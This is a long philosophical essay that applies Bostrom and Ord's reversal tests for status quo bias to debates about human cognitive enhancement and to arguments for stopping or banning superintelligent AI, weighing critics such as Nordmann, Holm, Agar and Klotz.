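Bostrom and Ord think the double reversal test is harder to answer than the simple reversal test. People who refuse to put the poison back have judged that returning to the old level would be bad, all things considered. Bostrom and Ord think this judgement already takes account of evolution, risk and the difficulty of adjusting.

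People might refuse because poisoning a water supply is a terrible thing to do, and not because they think 105 is better than 100. Bostrom and Ord grant that the difference between acting and allowing may matter morally, but say that it doesn't affect the consequences. We can also change the story to avoid this objection. Suppose the poison will stay in the pipes forever unless an engineer opens a valve and flushes it out. Most people would presumably want the engineer to open the valve, even though getting from 100 to 105 now requires an action.

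Others might worry that enhancing people directly would set a precedent for enhancing them again. Bostrom and Ord answer by repeating the story with one poison after another in the water. Each time, people take another therapy, and their intelligence rises when the poison disappears. Bostrom and Ord then ask when people should refuse the therapy or preserve the damage. If no point seems right, the precedent is harmless. But if the curve peaked at 130, people should stop there, and they might miss that point if they judged each step by its resemblance to the last.

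The double reversal test doesn't favour every change. If something threatened to make everyone shorter, people might have reason to take growth hormone. If the threat then disappeared, they might have reason to stop taking it, to avoid outgrowing their houses. Since they would reverse the intervention, the test gives them no reason to make everyone taller.

### What the double test leaves out

In 2009 the philosopher Christian Weidemann objected that the double reversal test is sometimes useful but can confuse the issue. He thought that for many proposed enhancements, the practical question may be whether the benefits outweigh the transition costs.

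The double reversal test could mislead, as an example with numbers shows. Suppose it costs 4 units to develop the therapy and give it to everyone. Avoiding a fall from 100 to 95 is worth 6, and rising from 100 to 105 is worth 3. When the poison arrives, people should pay 4 to avoid losing 6. When it vanishes, they should accept the gain of 3, which costs them nothing more. Bostrom and Ord expect both of these answers. But without the poison, people should decline the therapy, because they would be paying 4 to gain 3.

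Bostrom and Ord have a partial reply. The drawbacks of living with higher intelligence, such as needing new curricula and harder games, arise only when the poison fades, so people do weigh them when they decide whether to put it back. The drawbacks of the therapy itself arise earlier, when people have a stronger reason to accept them, but Bostrom and Ord stipulate that it is safe and affordable, so these are small. They also consider whether people in the story might find enhancement less disturbing because they had already got used to the therapy, but think this effect is too slight to be decisive.

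Their reply works for a cheap pill. It is weaker when the intervention is expensive or dangerous, because the story lets people treat the expense or danger as already past, when in reality they would have to accept it for the gain alone. Anyone who expects the main danger of superintelligence to come from building it could raise the same objection.

### Are people sets of adjustable quantities?

Nordmann (2007), a philosopher and historian of science, makes a more basic complaint in *If and Then*. He objects to ethical debates that treat remote technologies as if they were about to arrive, and he thinks the reversal test offers a false choice between believing that human nature is already at its best and endorsing cognitive enhancement. He concedes that this criticism doesn't straightforwardly apply to the double test, but thinks the double test shows even more clearly what is wrong. In his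 view, human beings are historical creatures, not "a collection of parameters" that we can optimise one at a time.

It is unfair to say that the reversal test poses a false choice. Critics can cite transition costs or risk, or agree with Sandel that we should move in the opposite direction, without believing that human nature is perfect. Bostrom and Ord do reject the usual defences in the case of intelligence, but they give separate arguments for doing so.

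The complaint about parameters is more interesting. Bostrom and Ord can reply that we judge changes in a single human capacity all the time. Almost everyone agrees, without needing a theory of human nature, that it would be foolish to lower one's own intelligence by eating lead paint. But quantities do interact. Builders make doorways to suit people's height, and teachers design lessons to suit their pupils' abilities. When a society has spent centuries fitting everything else to the present value of some quantity, it is unsurprising if a small change to that quantity alone makes things worse. The 3 per cent figure would then be too low. Supporters of the test can answer that societies could refit their doorways and lessons, which turns the objection into one about transition costs. That answer is convincing only when people know what would need refitting and could do it in time.

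Nordmann also objects to reversing the burden of proof. He points out that people who want action on global warming have to produce evidence that the threat is real, whereas Bostrom and Ord ask those who decline to prepare for an unknowable future of enhancement to justify themselves. He compares this with creationists who demand equal treatment for their doctrine because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution. The philosopher Steve Clarke, who has proposed his own rewording of the reversal test, thinks the comparison fails. He argues that creationists want to escape the scientific burden of proof and ignore overwhelming evidence for evolution, while no comparable evidence supports opposition to enhancement.

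The test also requires less than Nordmann suggests. It applies only to people who have already judged that a change would be bad, so someone who says that cognitive enhancement is too remote to judge has nothing to defend. *Burden of proof in bioethics*, which uses human enhancement as one of its examples, criticizes a bolder strategy, in which people place the burden of proof on their opponents and then say that we should accept a policy if the opponents fail to meet it. The reversal test does not justify that conclusion, because failing it only gives us grounds to suspect a bias.

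### Does imagining the reverse remove the bias?

Bostrom and Ord say the test is meant to remove any status quo bias that is present. An experiment on language models gives some reason to doubt that imagining a reversal is enough. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) studied omission bias using 218 pairs of moral dilemmas. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering in the road. In the first version, a friend who can kill the deer humanely will do so only if the driver tells them to, and the model has to say whether the driver should. In the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver objects, and the model has to say whether the driver should object. A model that answers no both times has recommended doing nothing, although the deer goes on suffering in the first case and dies quickly in the second.

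Eight language models, all small or fairly old, answered no to both versions of a dilemma 30 per cent of the time on average. The researchers next told the models to give a tentative answer, imagine the same situation with the default reversed, judge it afresh, and then answer the original question. The average rose to 57 per cent, and the rate rose for all eight models. The share of pairs in which a model favoured the same outcome in both versions fell from 64 to 42 per cent.

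Other instructions worked better. When the models had to state a general moral principle before answering, they answered no to both versions only 21 per cent of the time, and consistent answers rose to 68 per cent. Telling them to think step by step lowered the rate of answering no to both versions to 14 per cent. Both instructions also made the models recommend action in both versions more often, so part of the improvement came from replacing a bias toward inaction with a bias toward action. Lee and colleagues suggest that when a model starts by recommending inaction, its later reasoning may merely justify that answer.

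This is indirect evidence about status quo bias in people. The models also had an easier task than Bostrom and Ord's critics, because they didn't have to explain why they had rejected both changes, and having to explain may be what makes the test useful. Still, the order of the steps may matter for people too. Before thinking about raising or lowering intelligence, it may help to write down what intelligence is good for, then ask whether the present amount is likely to provide the most of those benefits.

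## Applying the tests to machine intelligence

Bostrom and Ord were concerned with human intelligence. A superintelligence would not change that directly, but it would change other quantities. We therefore have to choose which quantity goes up or down before we can ask opponents of superintelligence a reversed question. There are three natural candidates.

| What varies | The reversed question |
|---|---|
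| The intelligence of human beings | Would it be good if people became a little less intelligent? |
| Civilisation's problem-solving capacity, counting all its people, institutions and machines | Would it be good if civilisation became a little worse at curing diseases and settling disputes? |
| The capability of the strongest AI system | Would it be good if the best AI systems were a little weaker than today's? |

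### Who defends the present level of what?

Some of the people most firmly opposed to building superintelligence soon also want human intelligence to rise, so they do not think its present level is best. The blogger tsvibt, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), applies the reversal test to extinction risk in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). tsvibt thinks that making many people less clever would not reduce the risk, finds it implausible that the present level happens to be the safest, and concludes that raising it would probably reduce the risk, while admitting that this is not a proof. Yudkowsky and Soares also want cleverer people. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, another supplement to their book, they suggest that people one or two steps beyond Einstein might learn to notice their own mistakes well enough to make superintelligence safe.

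The reversed question about risk is harder than tsvibt's quick "no" suggests. tsvibt's sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, collects reasons why smarter people might make matters worse, without endorsing all of them. Greater intelligence could speed up fundamental AI research more than regulation, because the research depends heavily on difficult ideas, while regulation depends more on patient explanation and on politicians having time to understand the danger. Someone persuaded by this should say that a slightly less intelligent humanity would be safer from AI, because building it would take longer. That answer passes the reversal test, though a less intelligent humanity would also be worse at stopping pandemics.

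H.F. is more vulnerable to the reversal test. Someone who hopes for ten thousand more years of people much like us, and who would refuse both cleverer and duller descendants, has to explain why our present level of intelligence is about right. Aguirre also cites limits on the bioengineering of humans as a precedent for limits on AI, but he doesn't say that cleverer people would be a bad result, so he may object only to the method.

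Almost all the opponents want civilisation's capacity to rise. Aguirre hopes that "Tool AI", powerful systems that stay under human control, will transform medicine and speed up science. Yudkowsky and Soares would use narrow AI to help develop new treatments, and Scher and colleagues would exempt self-driving cars and other specialised systems from their restrictions. tsvibt adds the strategic reason that people would have less motive to gamble on AGI if millions of geniuses were already curing cancer.

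These answers pass the test, but they make the no-loss claim harder to defend. If more capacity is good, and a superintelligence that went well would supply far more of it than any tool, then S can equal G only if something cancels the gain. Perhaps capacity is worth less when people no longer direct it. Aguirre's fear that people would become spoiled children is one such worry. The disagreement is then about who should have the capacity rather than how much there should be.

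Opponents differ most over how capable the strongest AI system should be. Stop AI, a civil resistance group, wants to return to weaker systems. In an undated proposal, it demands that governments destroy every general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and ban such models permanently. It would first limit training to 10²⁵ operations and later cut the limit to 10¹², and it writes that a collapse of infrastructure would be better than human extinction. The losses it would accept are enormous, but it says yes to the reversed question, whether weaker AI would be better, so it does not have to justify keeping the present level.

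In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that he was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. In their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, he and Representative Greg Casar define superintelligence to include any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". This is a much lower bar than far exceeding the best human minds at nearly everything, and some systems on sale in 2026 arguably meet it. If so, supporters of the bill not only oppose stronger AI but also want AI to be weaker than it is now.

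Scher and colleagues come closest to defending the present level of AI, since they would stop further advances but let people keep using existing models. They need a reason to think that this level is better than a slightly lower or higher one. A good reason can be built from their point that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. The strongest systems already in wide use are the strongest ones that people have much evidence about, so moving to stronger systems would add unknown danger, while going back to weaker ones would give up known benefits. This argument resembles Bostrom's defence of the human heart, but the reason to expect the present value to be a good one is experience rather than evolution.

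### When the change is very large

Superintelligence would be far beyond human intelligence or present AI. Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote that the reversal test tends to be less conclusive about very large changes, because a wide stretch of a scale is more likely to contain a local optimum than a narrow one.

If the three peaks lie at random on the scale of 101 levels, a jump of 40 levels misses any one of them about 60 per cent of the time. It therefore has about a 22 per cent chance (0.6³) of missing all three and a 78 per cent chance of passing at least one. The chance of passing at least one is about 27 per cent for a jump of ten levels and 3 per cent for a single step. Somebody at level 50 who rejects both a rise of 40 and a fall of 40 is committed only to there being a peak somewhere between 10 and 90, and the chance of that is about 99 per cent. Rejecting both changes is therefore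 no sign of bias when they are that large.

One can think that moderately more intelligence would be good and vastly more would be bad. Suppose that on some scale of intelligence we are at 50, life would be best at 60, and 90 would be much worse than now. Someone who believes this would welcome a rise of 10 and refuse a rise of 40, without claiming that the current level is best.

The curve could dip after 60 and then climb to a higher peak at 90, so passing a peak doesn't necessarily mean ending up somewhere worse. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to raise their intelligence to our level. The tribe could hardly have foreseen poetry, music or modern medicine, and most of us are glad the change happened. The example shows that a very large jump can end well. But we are judging a change that benefited us, and *Australopithecus*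 is extinct, so we can't compare our judgment with theirs.

The caveat also weakens tsvibt's argument. In the sequel, the author has in mind gains of 30 or 50 IQ points (two to three standard deviations), enough to turn an average person into a genius. The reversal test supports making people slightly cleverer more strongly than it supports creating a generation of geniuses.

To find out whether opponents of superintelligence can rely on the caveat, we can ask them whether AI slightly better than today's would be good if progress stopped there. People who say yes may hold a view like the one with a peak at 60. People who say no, and who also reject slightly weaker AI, have to explain why the present level is best. Many will answer that progress wouldn't stop there, because companies that reached 55 would press on to 90. That prediction may well be true, but it doesn't show that level 55 itself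 would be bad.

### Improving minds and adding new ones

The reversal test is persuasive because almost everyone agrees that it would be foolish to make oneself less intelligent. But we don't always extend that judgement to others. A general would be glad if the enemy's officers became slightly less intelligent. People who see AI as a rival can therefore consistently want it to be weaker, even if they would hate to lose any of their own intelligence.

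Bostrom and Ord apply the reversal test to minds that don't exist yet. When people doubt that it would be better for newborns to have greater mental capacities, Bostrom and Ord ask them whether it would be better for newborns to have lesser ones. They also point out that existing people could benefit from a more capable younger generation, which might look after them in old age and cure more diseases. Machines might supply the same benefits. But newborns grow up in our families and share our emotions, so someone can approve of cleverer children without approving of cleverer machines.

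Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this difference in their case for enhancing people. They call humans "pre-aligned", meaning that even the cleverest people have the same basic social motives as everyone else, and they expect modestly enhanced people to keep those motives. They expect an AI's motives to be vastly different from ours, even if it is trained to sound like us. They admit that a team of enhanced geniuses might try to seize power, so they want to enhance visibly altruistic people slowly, in well-designed institutions. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, they say that augmented humans could never match a superintelligence, but that humanity should augment people anyway.

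Their argument is about goals. Moving from human to machine minds changes both intelligence and goals, whereas the reversal test is designed for one quantity at a time. Someone who rejects the move may have no objection to greater intelligence as such. But comparing S with G already assumes that the machine's goals turned out well. Alien goals therefore support the bad-bet claim or the not-yet claim, but do little to support the no-loss claim. A defender of the no-loss claim would have to say that benefits count for less when they come from, or go to, a new kind of mind.

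The difference between improving a mind and replacing it also becomes less clear as the improvement grows. Bostrom and Ord concede that a radical enhancement might turn somebody into a different person, which could be bad for the original person. They reply that children change profoundly as they grow up, and we don't think this is bad for them. The comparison is fair for moderate enhancement, because children grow into the kind of creature their parents already are. It is much weaker for superintelligence, because nobody has ever grown into one.

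### A double reversal case for AI

This invented case follows Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test. Birth rates have fallen, fewer young people are becoming scientists, and the world's research capacity is about to drop from 100 to 95. Engineers offer safe, cheap AI tools that read papers and plan experiments, which would add 5. Most people would take the tools and stay at 100. Forty years later, birth rates have recovered and the universities are full again, so research capacity will rise to 105 if nobody acts. Most people would presumably not want governments to switch off the tools or turn young scientists away to get back to 100. By Bostrom and Ord's reasoning, they should favour the tools even if scientists had never become scarce.

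The case is weaker than the poisoned water supply in one respect. The people in that story would have to damage their own brains to get back to their old level, whereas here they would only have to switch off some software. People put their crutches away once a broken leg has healed, and nobody concludes that healthy people should use crutches. So the argument works only if the tools would still be useful after the scientists came back. They probably would be, because many diseases would still be uncured. Anyone who would switch them off has to name a harm that was worth bearing during the shortage but isn't now. For example, young scientists might never learn their craft if machines did the routine work.

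This case supports increasing civilisation's problem-solving capacity with tools that people control, which most opponents of superintelligence already want. To test a view about the strongest AI system, we need a case in which AI itself is about to become weaker. Suppose a war cuts the computing power available for training AI to a third. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a year of better algorithms would make up for the loss and keep AI as capable as before. Then the chip factories reopen. If nobody acts, developers will have three times the effective computing power they had before the war. Should governments restrict the chips or the new algorithms to keep AI at its old level?

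Scher and colleagues would presumably say yes, since they propose restricting both. Their answer is no more absurd than stopping the growth hormone in Bostrom and Ord's example about height. Members of Stop AI would give a different answer from the start, because they would welcome the fall in AI capability and wouldn't want anyone to make up for it.

The double reversal test is therefore a much stronger challenge to people who would refuse better research tools than to people who would refuse stronger AI. It depends on wide agreement that undoing the intervention would be foolish. People agree about this for brains, and probably for research, but they disagree for AI capability.

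The test is even weaker if only a superintelligence could make up for the lost research, because the danger of building it would have passed by the time the scientists returned.

### Where a relinquisher could stop

Suppose the case of the missing scientists keeps recurring. Each time, better tools fill the gap, the scientists return, and nobody switches the tools off. If each round adds 5 per cent to research capacity, capacity doubles within 15 rounds and reaches ten times its original level within 48. As in Bostrom and Ord's series of poisonings, relinquishers who accept the early rounds have to explain how the later ones differ.

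They need to say what goes wrong and roughly when, but they needn't name an exact round. A room at 60 degrees Celsius is certainly too hot, even though nobody can say which half-degree of warming made it so.

Rising danger could be the reason to stop, even if it rises smoothly. Suppose each round brings a benefit of 5, a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000, and the chance of disaster starts at 0.01 per cent and doubles each round. In the sixth round the chance is 0.32 per cent, so the expected loss is 3.2 and the round is worthwhile. In the seventh the expected loss is 6.4, so people should refuse it, although it looks much like the sixth. If the danger were four times as great as they thought, they would stop only two rounds too late. That is some comfort to people with poor estimates, though the two extra rounds would be the most dangerous they had taken.

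Aguirre would draw the line at a kind of system, AGI, because he thinks its combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence would allow machines to replace people wholesale. Research capacity could keep rising without AGI, as people built better tools and combined them, so his reason for stopping doesn't depend on any particular level of capacity. But autonomy, generality and intelligence all come in degrees, so developers could approach the line in small steps and argue about each one. Aguirre also proposes hard caps on computing power, which are easier to check.

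Scher and colleagues would stop before AI systems can automate AI research, because such systems might produce substantially superhuman successors within months or a few years. Stop AI put the point of no return in the same place. This is the most convincing stopping point, because until then people can look at the results of each round before deciding on the next, but afterwards one decision could set off dozens of rounds. Someone who accepts steps of 5 per cent can reasonably refuse a step of unknown size.

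All these stopping points depend on danger or on losing the power to decide. People who make the no-loss claim think nothing would be lost by stopping even if every later round were safe and people could turn back at any time. They therefore have to find a round after which more cures and knowledge would no longer make life better on balance.

### Present level or present course?

Bostrom and Ord needed an imaginary poison to separate the present level of intelligence from what will happen if nobody acts. With AI in late 2026, the two already differ because systems improve from month to month. Keeping AI at its present level would require action, since the present course is to continue building.

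Holding machine intelligence at a fixed level would take a great deal of action. Scher and colleagues explain that limiting the size of training runs would not be enough by itself. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ operations five years from now would produce a system as capable as one trained with about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. A single invention can speed progress further. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research, have inspectors interview researchers, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 leading AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Under Sanders and Casar's bill, people who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

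Supporters of building superintelligence treat the present course as the status quo, and campaigners for a ban do too when it suits their case. Hardin, announcing the Statement on Superintelligence, reported that only 5 per cent of Americans polled supported the "current status quo of unregulated development".

Pollsters have come close to asking a reversal question about the pace of AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a survey in which 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 8 per cent said "too slow" and 27 per cent said "about right". The reversal test challenges only the last group. They are defending a pace that companies and governments have set largely by competing with one another, and it would be a coincidence if this were also the best pace for everybody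 else. They may still have a reason to keep it. President Trump, for example, opposes slowing down because he thinks China would gain an advantage, which is an argument about the risk of changing the pace rather than the merits of the present one.

The majority who said "too fast" might also be biased, since slower development would keep the world closer to what they are used to. But if the poll CBS News reported in *Will AI harm humans?* is accurate, Americans want to slow AI development, not stop it, so few of that majority can simply be attached to the present level of AI. On many of the assumptions Bostrom models, the best strategy is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, so he isn't defending the present level or the present pace either.

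The poison story is a better comparison for research tools that people already use and understand than for superintelligence. Supporters of building superintelligence could compare our position to the moment when the poison is about to vanish and holding intelligence down seems absurd. But the people in the story know that the rise will end at 105, they have lived with the therapy for years, and the minds that will improve are their own. Nobody knows where the rise in AI capability will end.

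People who want to hold AI at its present level can check themselves by asking where they would have stopped a year ago. If they would have chosen last year's level then, they should have a good reason for choosing a higher one now, such as a year of safe experience with the newer systems. Without one, they are probably just favouring whatever level is current. Status quo bias now works partly in favour of building, because building is the present course. After ten or twenty years of a successful ban, having no stronger AI would be both the present level and the present course, so the bias would work against people who wanted to lift the ban.

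## Reasons offered for thinking the present level of intelligence is best

The no-loss claim is that superintelligence would add nothing on balance even if it went as well as it could. Fear of disaster cannot justify this claim, so its supporters need a reason to think that the world already has enough intelligence, or too much. Critics of human enhancement have offered several. Most of these critics were thinking about people, and an argument that is sound for human brains may still fail for machines, which could add intelligence without changing anyone's brain.

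### Has evolution already found the best level?

An obvious way to answer the reversal test is to appeal to natural selection:

1. For hundreds of thousands of years, natural selection favoured people whose brains suited the lives they led.
2. If slightly more or slightly less intelligence had suited them better, selection would have shifted the level.
3. The present level is therefore a local optimum.

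Bostrom and Ord accept this kind of argument for the size of the heart, but they give four reasons why it fails for intelligence.

Our surroundings have changed. A taste for sugar was useful when sugar was scarce and is harmful now that it is plentiful. Similarly, nobody on the savannah had to do long division or concentrate on a page of text for three hours.

The drawbacks of intelligence have changed too. Bostrom and Anders Sandberg (2008) note in *The Wisdom of Nature* that the brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and about 60 per cent in newborns. This was a serious drawback when food was scarce. Large heads also made childbirth more dangerous, and a longer childhood made children more likely to die before they could reproduce. Plentiful food and Caesarean sections have reduced these drawbacks, so the best brain size may be larger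 now than it was then.

Evolution can also miss a good solution. A trait that needs several mutations at once, each harmful by itself, may never appear. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) suggests that this is why we still have an appendix. People might be better off without one, but a smaller appendix becomes infected more easily, so selection may be unable to shrink it until it disappears. Even helpful mutations spread slowly. One that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent takes about 9,200 generations to go from a frequency of 0.01 per cent to 50 per cent. At 25 years to a generation, that is 230,000 years, which is most of the time our species has existed.

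Finally, natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, whether or not they make anyone's life better. For example, people soon get used to good fortune. This may have kept our ancestors from becoming complacent, but it leaves us less happy than we might be.

These objections remove a reason to think the present level is best, but they do not show that a higher one would be better. A particular enhancement might still have a hidden drawback. Bostrom and Sandberg look for such drawbacks by asking why, if the change would be an improvement, we have not already evolved that way. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge and accept three kinds of answer. The trade-offs may have changed since we evolved, evolution may have been unable to produce the change, or we may value something that evolution did not favour.

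Suppose a pill improves memory. If we can work out what disadvantage better memory would have had for our ancestors, and we are willing to accept it, we have less to fear. If we can't think of any disadvantage, we should be wary, because there may be one we haven't noticed. Scientists engineered mice with better memories, and the mice were also more sensitive to pain. Bostrom and colleagues are similarly cautious about drugs that let people sleep less, since sleep has functions that nobody fully understands.

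The challenge is easy to meet for machines. Evolution could probably never have produced high-performance silicon chips, however useful they might have been, so their absence from our bodies is no sign of a hidden drawback. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that engineered parts may still fit badly with evolved ones.

A defender of the no-loss claim could try to extend the argument from bodies to societies. Centuries of trial and error have matched our laws, schools and markets to human intelligence, so perhaps we should leave the match alone. Bostrom and colleagues quote G. K. Chesterton's advice that a reformer who wants to clear away a fence should first find out what it is for. But we lack superintelligence because nobody has known how to build it, not because someone kept it out of the world for a reason we have since forgotten. The match between institutions and human intelligence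 is a good reason to expect a difficult transition, but it doesn't show that life afterwards would be no better.

### Is intelligence only worth having if others lack it?

Kean Birch's argument about cleverer children had a broader predecessor. In 1994 the bioethicist Søren Holm argued, in a passage that Bostrom and Ord quote, that a general improvement in height, strength or intelligence might benefit nobody. Applied to intelligence, his reasoning goes roughly like this:

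1. Greater intelligence benefits a person by raising their social status.
2. If everybody becomes more intelligent, nobody's status rises.
3. Intelligence seems to have no general connection with happiness, and there is little evidence that more of it leads to a better world.
4. A general rise in intelligence would therefore benefit nobody.

Holm asked what would happen to the status of Eton, Oxford and Cambridge if everybody could go there. Economists call such status a positional good because its value depends on how many other people have it.

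Intelligence might help someone in three ways, which we can separate by writing the benefit to a person as *r*(own − average) + *a*(own) + *b*(average). The first term is the value of rank, the second is what people gain from their own intelligence whatever their rank, and the third is what they gain from living among intelligent people. If everybody's intelligence rises by 10 points, the first term stays the same and each person gains 10(*a* + *b*). Holm's conclusion therefore requires *a* + *b* to be about zero.

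The benefits of height may come almost entirely from being taller than other people. When everyone at a concert stands on tiptoe, nobody sees any better. Literacy, by contrast, has benefits that remain when everyone has it. It once brought status because few people could read. In countries where almost everyone can, it brings hardly any status, but people still enjoy novels (*a*) and benefit from having doctors who have read medical textbooks (*b*). The third term could be very large for intelligence, because one person's discovery can help millions who don't understand it. For example, the eradication of smallpox protected people without raising their rank above anyone else's.

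Holm's third premise is that such benefits are not large, and his doubt about happiness is the most plausible part of it. If people get used to every improvement, then neither cures nor knowledge would make them happier for long, and S might equal G. But the same reasoning implies that past improvements were also worth little. Life expectancy at birth in the United States rose from about 48 years to about 78 during the twentieth century, and hardly anyone would give those years back, even if Americans in 1900 were just as happy. Nor can adaptation make up for dying in childhood. A superintelligence might also find safe ways to raise the level of happiness to which people return, which evolution did not select for.

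Humans are the most intelligent species on Earth, and H.F. hopes that they will remain so. This rank is a positional good that would disappear if anyone built superintelligence. Suppose astronomers discovered a peaceful and far more intelligent civilisation in a distant galaxy, and it never visited us. We would no longer rank first, but it is hard to see why our friendships or our music would be worth less. If that civilisation moved to Earth and began making our decisions, we would have a much better reason to complain, but the reason would be our loss of control rather than our loss of rank.

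### Goods that fit human abilities

A more serious argument is that the best things in human life depend on our having roughly human abilities. The philosopher Nicholas Agar defends a version of it in *Humanity's End* (2010). Agar has no objection to moderate enhancement. He opposes radical enhancement, which would raise people's abilities far beyond anything that human beings can now do. He thinks that what is valuable can depend on what kind of creature one is, so experiences that are rightly precious to us might mean nothing to our radically enhanced successors. The argument might run as follows:

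1. Achievement, friendship and love owe much of their value to the fit between these activities and beings with roughly our abilities.
2. An enormous increase in intelligence would destroy that fit.
3. Such an increase could therefore leave us worse off, even if it were perfectly safe.

Kass, in *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*, expresses a broader fear, that biotechnology could undermine "the highest and richest possibilities of human life". Bailey (2011), a science writer who defends enhancement, quotes the bioethicist Elizabeth Fenton's reply that greater intelligence or athletic ability would threaten none of the central human capabilities, such as health, imagination, emotion, practical reason and friendship. This is convincing for modest improvements, since clever people already form friendships. It is less convincing against Agar, because two friends who understand each other now might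 not stay friends if one of them came to think a thousand times faster.

McKibben opens *Enough* with a marathon he ran. He argues that if engineers had built a runner's endurance into her genes, she could no longer tell whether finishing the race was her own achievement. But ordinary improvements in running haven't made marathons less valuable. Johnny Hayes won the Olympic marathon in 1908 in a little under two hours and 56 minutes, a time that many amateurs now beat, and spectators admire today's champions at least as much as they admired him. The standard for an achievement rises with people's abilities. If friendship and craftsmanship adapt in the same way, their value would be about the same at levels of ability slightly above or below ours, and the present level would not be the best one. Agar can accept this, since he objects only to very large changes.

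The argument also concerns what would happen if *we* became superintelligent. People who build a superintelligent machine keep their own abilities, so their activities can still suit them. Cars have been faster than marathon runners for more than a century, and a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but people still run marathons and play chess. Someone persuaded by Agar even has a reason to prefer that any vast increase in intelligence happen in machines, because people could then enjoy some of the benefits without outgrowing their lives.

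Not all achievements are like chess, however, because a medical researcher wants people to have a cure, whereas a chess player wants to play. If a machine finds the cure first, the researcher loses a chance to do something that people needed, and playing at research afterwards would not replace it. This would be a real loss, and nurses, teachers and parents might face it too, but the patients would gain. To conclude that nothing is gained overall, we would have to think it at least as good for people to stay ill so that researchers can have the satisfaction of curing them, and few researchers would agree with that.

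A superintelligence that cared about people might also leave some of the work to them, as a good teacher leaves pupils to do their own homework. This would preserve puzzles and exploration better than it would preserve the feeling of being needed. People still climb mountains that have cable cars, but a parent with a sick child will not refuse a better doctor in order to feel needed. The human-scale argument therefore gives a good reason to think G is lower than enthusiasts suppose. To establish that G is as low as S, its defenders would have to show that losing the chance to be needed matters more than everything people need.

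Fukuyama's argument is about equality rather than achievement. He thinks equality rests on a shared human quality, which he calls Factor X and does not reduce to reason, language or any other single trait. Biotechnology could divide humanity into groups that no longer share it. This gives him no reason to regard the present level of intelligence as ideal, since people would remain equal if everybody's intelligence rose together. Machines would not change human nature either. If they had minds that deserved respect, we would have to ask how their standing compared with ours, but people would still share as much with one another as they do now.

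### The lifespan that a bioethics council left alone

Longer life is one of the main benefits that people expect from superintelligence, so an argument that it would not be a benefit bears directly on G. *Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report by the President's Council on Bioethics, argues that knowing our time is short makes us act promptly and commit ourselves to what we do. People with endless tomorrows might put off having children. Healthy elders might keep their jobs for decades, leaving the young with no positions to move into and institutions with fewer new ideas. The council therefore worried that longer lives might be attractive to each individual but bad for everybody together. This resembles Holm's positional argument, except that here the general improvement could do active harm.

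These worries led the council to raise the reversed question of whether the lengthening of life had already gone too far. It then avoided the question by pointing out that the average lifespan had risen but the maximum had hardly changed. Doctors had helped more people to complete a natural life without making the natural life longer. According to a commentary in The New Atlantis, the council called the moral case for living longer "very strong" and approved of two of the three ways of extending life, but distrusted the third, slowing ageing itself.

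The distinction between average and maximum lifespan has some force, because much of the rise in the average came from saving children, which doesn't push anyone's expected death further away in adulthood. But a twenty-year-old American in 2000 could also expect to live about fifteen years longer than one in 1900. If a more distant death weakens people's commitments, those fifteen years should already have done some damage, yet the council did not want to reverse the gain. Its reasons concern how long people expect to live, so they apply whether or not anyone lives past the current maximum.

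The distinction is also hard to maintain in medicine. *Thinking About Aging*, an essay in the religious journal *First Things*, concedes that people who want to defeat disease may find it hard to oppose work that slows ageing, because ageing makes us more vulnerable to disease. Slowing ageing might do more for health than curing diseases one at a time.

Even if the council was right about ageing, only one of the benefits of superintelligence would no longer count as a benefit. A cure for childhood cancer would still count, because it would help people to complete a natural life, which the council wanted.

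### Is the present level already too high?

Someone can pass the reversal test by saying that less intelligence would be better. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, comes closer to this than most. He suspects that general intelligence, the flexible kind that humans have, may in the long run be bad for the survival of the species that possess it. In outline:

1. How long a lineage lasts is a good measure of a biological strategy, and one that does not favour intelligent species from the start.
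2. Horseshoe crabs have lasted about 450 million years without general intelligence. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 300,000 and can already destroy itself.
3. General intelligence appears to be the only biological strategy that creates threats to the existence of the species using it.
4. The long-term value of general intelligence is therefore uncertain, and may be negative.

Klotz adds evidence from mass extinctions. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, about three-quarters of all species died out. The survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to burrow or live in water. Mammals developed larger brains mainly after the extinction. Klotz also cites a 2016 study which found that mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction, because they have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters.

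The comparison is unfair because horseshoe crabs have lasted 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens* only if we count "*Limulus* and related genera" against a single species. A typical mammal species lasts only about a million years, but our own lineage goes back much further than the 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens*, to mammals that survived the asteroid. Klotz admits that the comparison also suffers from survivorship bias, since horseshoe crabs are famous because they survived, and we hear less about the countless unintelligent lineages that did not.

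Less intelligent animals can also bring ruin on themselves. In 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea. They multiplied to about 6,000, ate most of the lichen they lived on, and fell to 42 after a harsh winter. This was only one herd, though, and Klotz is right that no other animal has become able to endanger its entire species in so many ways at once. By his count, our species took about 290,000 years to invent farming and only another 10,000 to invent nuclear weapons.

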